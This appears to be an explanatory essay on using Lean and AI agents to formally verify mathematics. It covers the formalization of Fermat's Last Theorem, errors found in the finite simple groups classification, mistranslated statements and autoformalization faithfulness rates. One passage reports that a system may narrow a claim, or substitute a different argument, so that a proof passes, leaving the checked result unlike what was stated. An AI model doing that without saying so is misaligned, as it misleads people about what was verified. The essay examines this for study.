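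The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can use a theorem from the map without reading its proof. This resembles Meyerson and colleagues' solution to the Tower of Hanoi, in which each model call included only the information needed for the next move. Unlike in that experiment, the agents also had to decide which theorems to prove.

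Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code on a 96-core machine and ran Comparator on it. The new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, but an existing formal proof covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that the original proof was right, so he writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", but he was excited because it showed that AI can formalize thousands of pages of published mathematics in days. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had repeated the work with 1,000 agents and an early version of a newer model.

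Axiom's project found errors that human readers had missed in the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the classification is a proof that a certain list of them is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 were more noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on.

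*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the theorem's 1986 proof relies on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it by another route. So for 40 years, one of the most important proofs in mathematics contained a false premise, much like the false equivalence in the failed attempts at Martin Hairer's question. Lean requires a proof of such a premise, so the agents could not simply accept it.

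In November Axiom also released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes this version as a library whose theorems people and AI agents can use directly in new proofs. This helps hold a model to a set of facts, because every theorem comes with its exact conditions and Lean rejects any proof that doesn't meet them. For example, Lean would have rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's faulty step about invariant measures.

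### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reviewing the meaning as a separate task. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after human experts translated the problems into formal language for them.

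Buzzard gives an example of a mistranslation. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that Anthropic's version avoids the mistake by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

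A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a model mistranslates GPT-4's step, writing the assumption as |z² + z + 1| = −1. An absolute value is never negative, so no z satisfies the assumption. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that |z² + z| = 0, which would be valid but irrelevant to the exam problem.

Comparator confirmed that Anthropic's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have carefully checked. The statements of other theorems are harder to check because Mathlib lacks the concepts they need. Buzzard notes that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of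 definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

He considers the fact that Axiom's statement has a proof to be the best evidence that it is right. If a faulty definition had removed a group from the list, the list would be incomplete and the statement would be false. But a proof would not reveal every mistake. If a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list.

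### How often translations are wrong

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by machine. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements, measuring how often the translation compiled, meaning that Lean could read it, and how often it also kept the original meaning. An agent that could use Lean and other tools produced code that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two language models from different families agreed that the translation was faithful for only 57.7 per cent.

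The judges were too strict in some cases, but human reviewers confirmed translation errors in 23.8 per cent of all the statements, which means that more than a quarter of the translations that compiled were wrong. Feedback from Lean helped the agent write code that compiled, but nearly half of the extra translations gained this way failed the check for meaning. A model can learn from an error message that a statement is badly formed, but not which theorem the mathematician meant.

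Other systems have done better. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts in optimization compared the formal versions of 20 research papers with the originals, with two experts reading each paper. They found no unfaithful statements in 13 papers and 21 in the other seven. Lean had accepted all 21, and their proofs had no gaps. The system can revise a statement while trying to prove it, so it may narrow a claim to complete the proof. In *M2F* (2026), which covers textbooks as well as papers, a human audit led to no corrections.

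People also make these mistakes. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol then revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A model that translates badly may therefore still be useful for finding errors in someone else's translation.

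### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a checked proof does not show that the written proof is sound. A model that finds a gap while translating the written proof can fill it with a different argument, and Lean will accept the new argument if it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof it was meant to verify. This casts doubt on the written argument as an explanation, but not on the theorem that Lean checked.

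Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This means no algorithm can always translate such prose correctly. The theorem concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't predict how often a system will fail on ordinary papers.

Asher found smaller differences in the Fermat proof. He had one AI agent compare parts of the Lean code with the papers it cites, and a second agent check the comparison. Some intermediate theorems covered only the special case the proof needed, and others used different definitions. None of the differences he investigated revealed an error in the papers or the code. Readers can rely on the final theorem but cannot assume that Lean has verified every cited result in its published form.

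### The formal part of OpenAI's October release

Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs, but that as of 10 October no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The proof about the zeta function is among the easiest to check, since its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

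By 12 November, outsiders had made some progress. Buzzard writes on Xena that the release contains Lean code for 290 theorems, and that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that nobody had yet systematically made the necessary checks for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

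The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Lean reliably catches sign errors that break an argument, because its kernel checks every line of algebra.

### Reasoning outside mathematics

Researchers have also tried to check everyday reasoning by translating it into logic. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method that Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model translates the question into a program, and a conventional solver runs the program to get the answer. For the earlier sheet about rod A, the translation could be:

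- copper(rod A)
- for every x, if copper(x), then conducts(x)

From these two lines, the solver derives conducts(rod A). A user's wrong guess cannot change what the solver derives from them, but it could affect how the model translates the sheet, for instance by leading it to omit the second line.

VeriCoT, introduced by Feng and colleagues in 2025, checks a chain of thought that a model has already written. A model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language built around words such as "every", "some", "not" and "if", and identifies the step's premises, which can come from the supplied text, earlier steps or common knowledge. A solver then tests whether the step follows from those premises. The solver cannot check whether a premise attributed to common knowledge is true, so a step that rests on an unsupported premise can still pass.

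Some sentences in Pham and colleagues' benchmark are much harder to translate into logic than others. "Berto does not go to Canada or the UK" is easy, and a solver would reject a later step in which Berto goes to Canada. "Almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas" is harder, because first-order logic has no built-in way to express "almost all". If the model translates it as "every", the solver will accept the conclusion that every advance raises such dilemmas, which is the error the benchmark's annotators marked. In another passage, the definition of fraud depends on what a seller knows, so the translation also needs rules about knowledge.

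A measured fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, can be stated in Lean but cannot be proved from the axioms of mathematics. A proof that uses it has to assume it, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the measurement.

Physics problems like the leaning stick combine both difficulties. Someone has to state the laws of equilibrium as assumptions and turn "smooth wall" and "rough floor" into forces. If a model wrongly translates the wall's push as horizontal, it can validly derive the wrong friction, and Lean will accept every step. The application error is then in the assumptions, where the kernel cannot detect it, although a physicist could.
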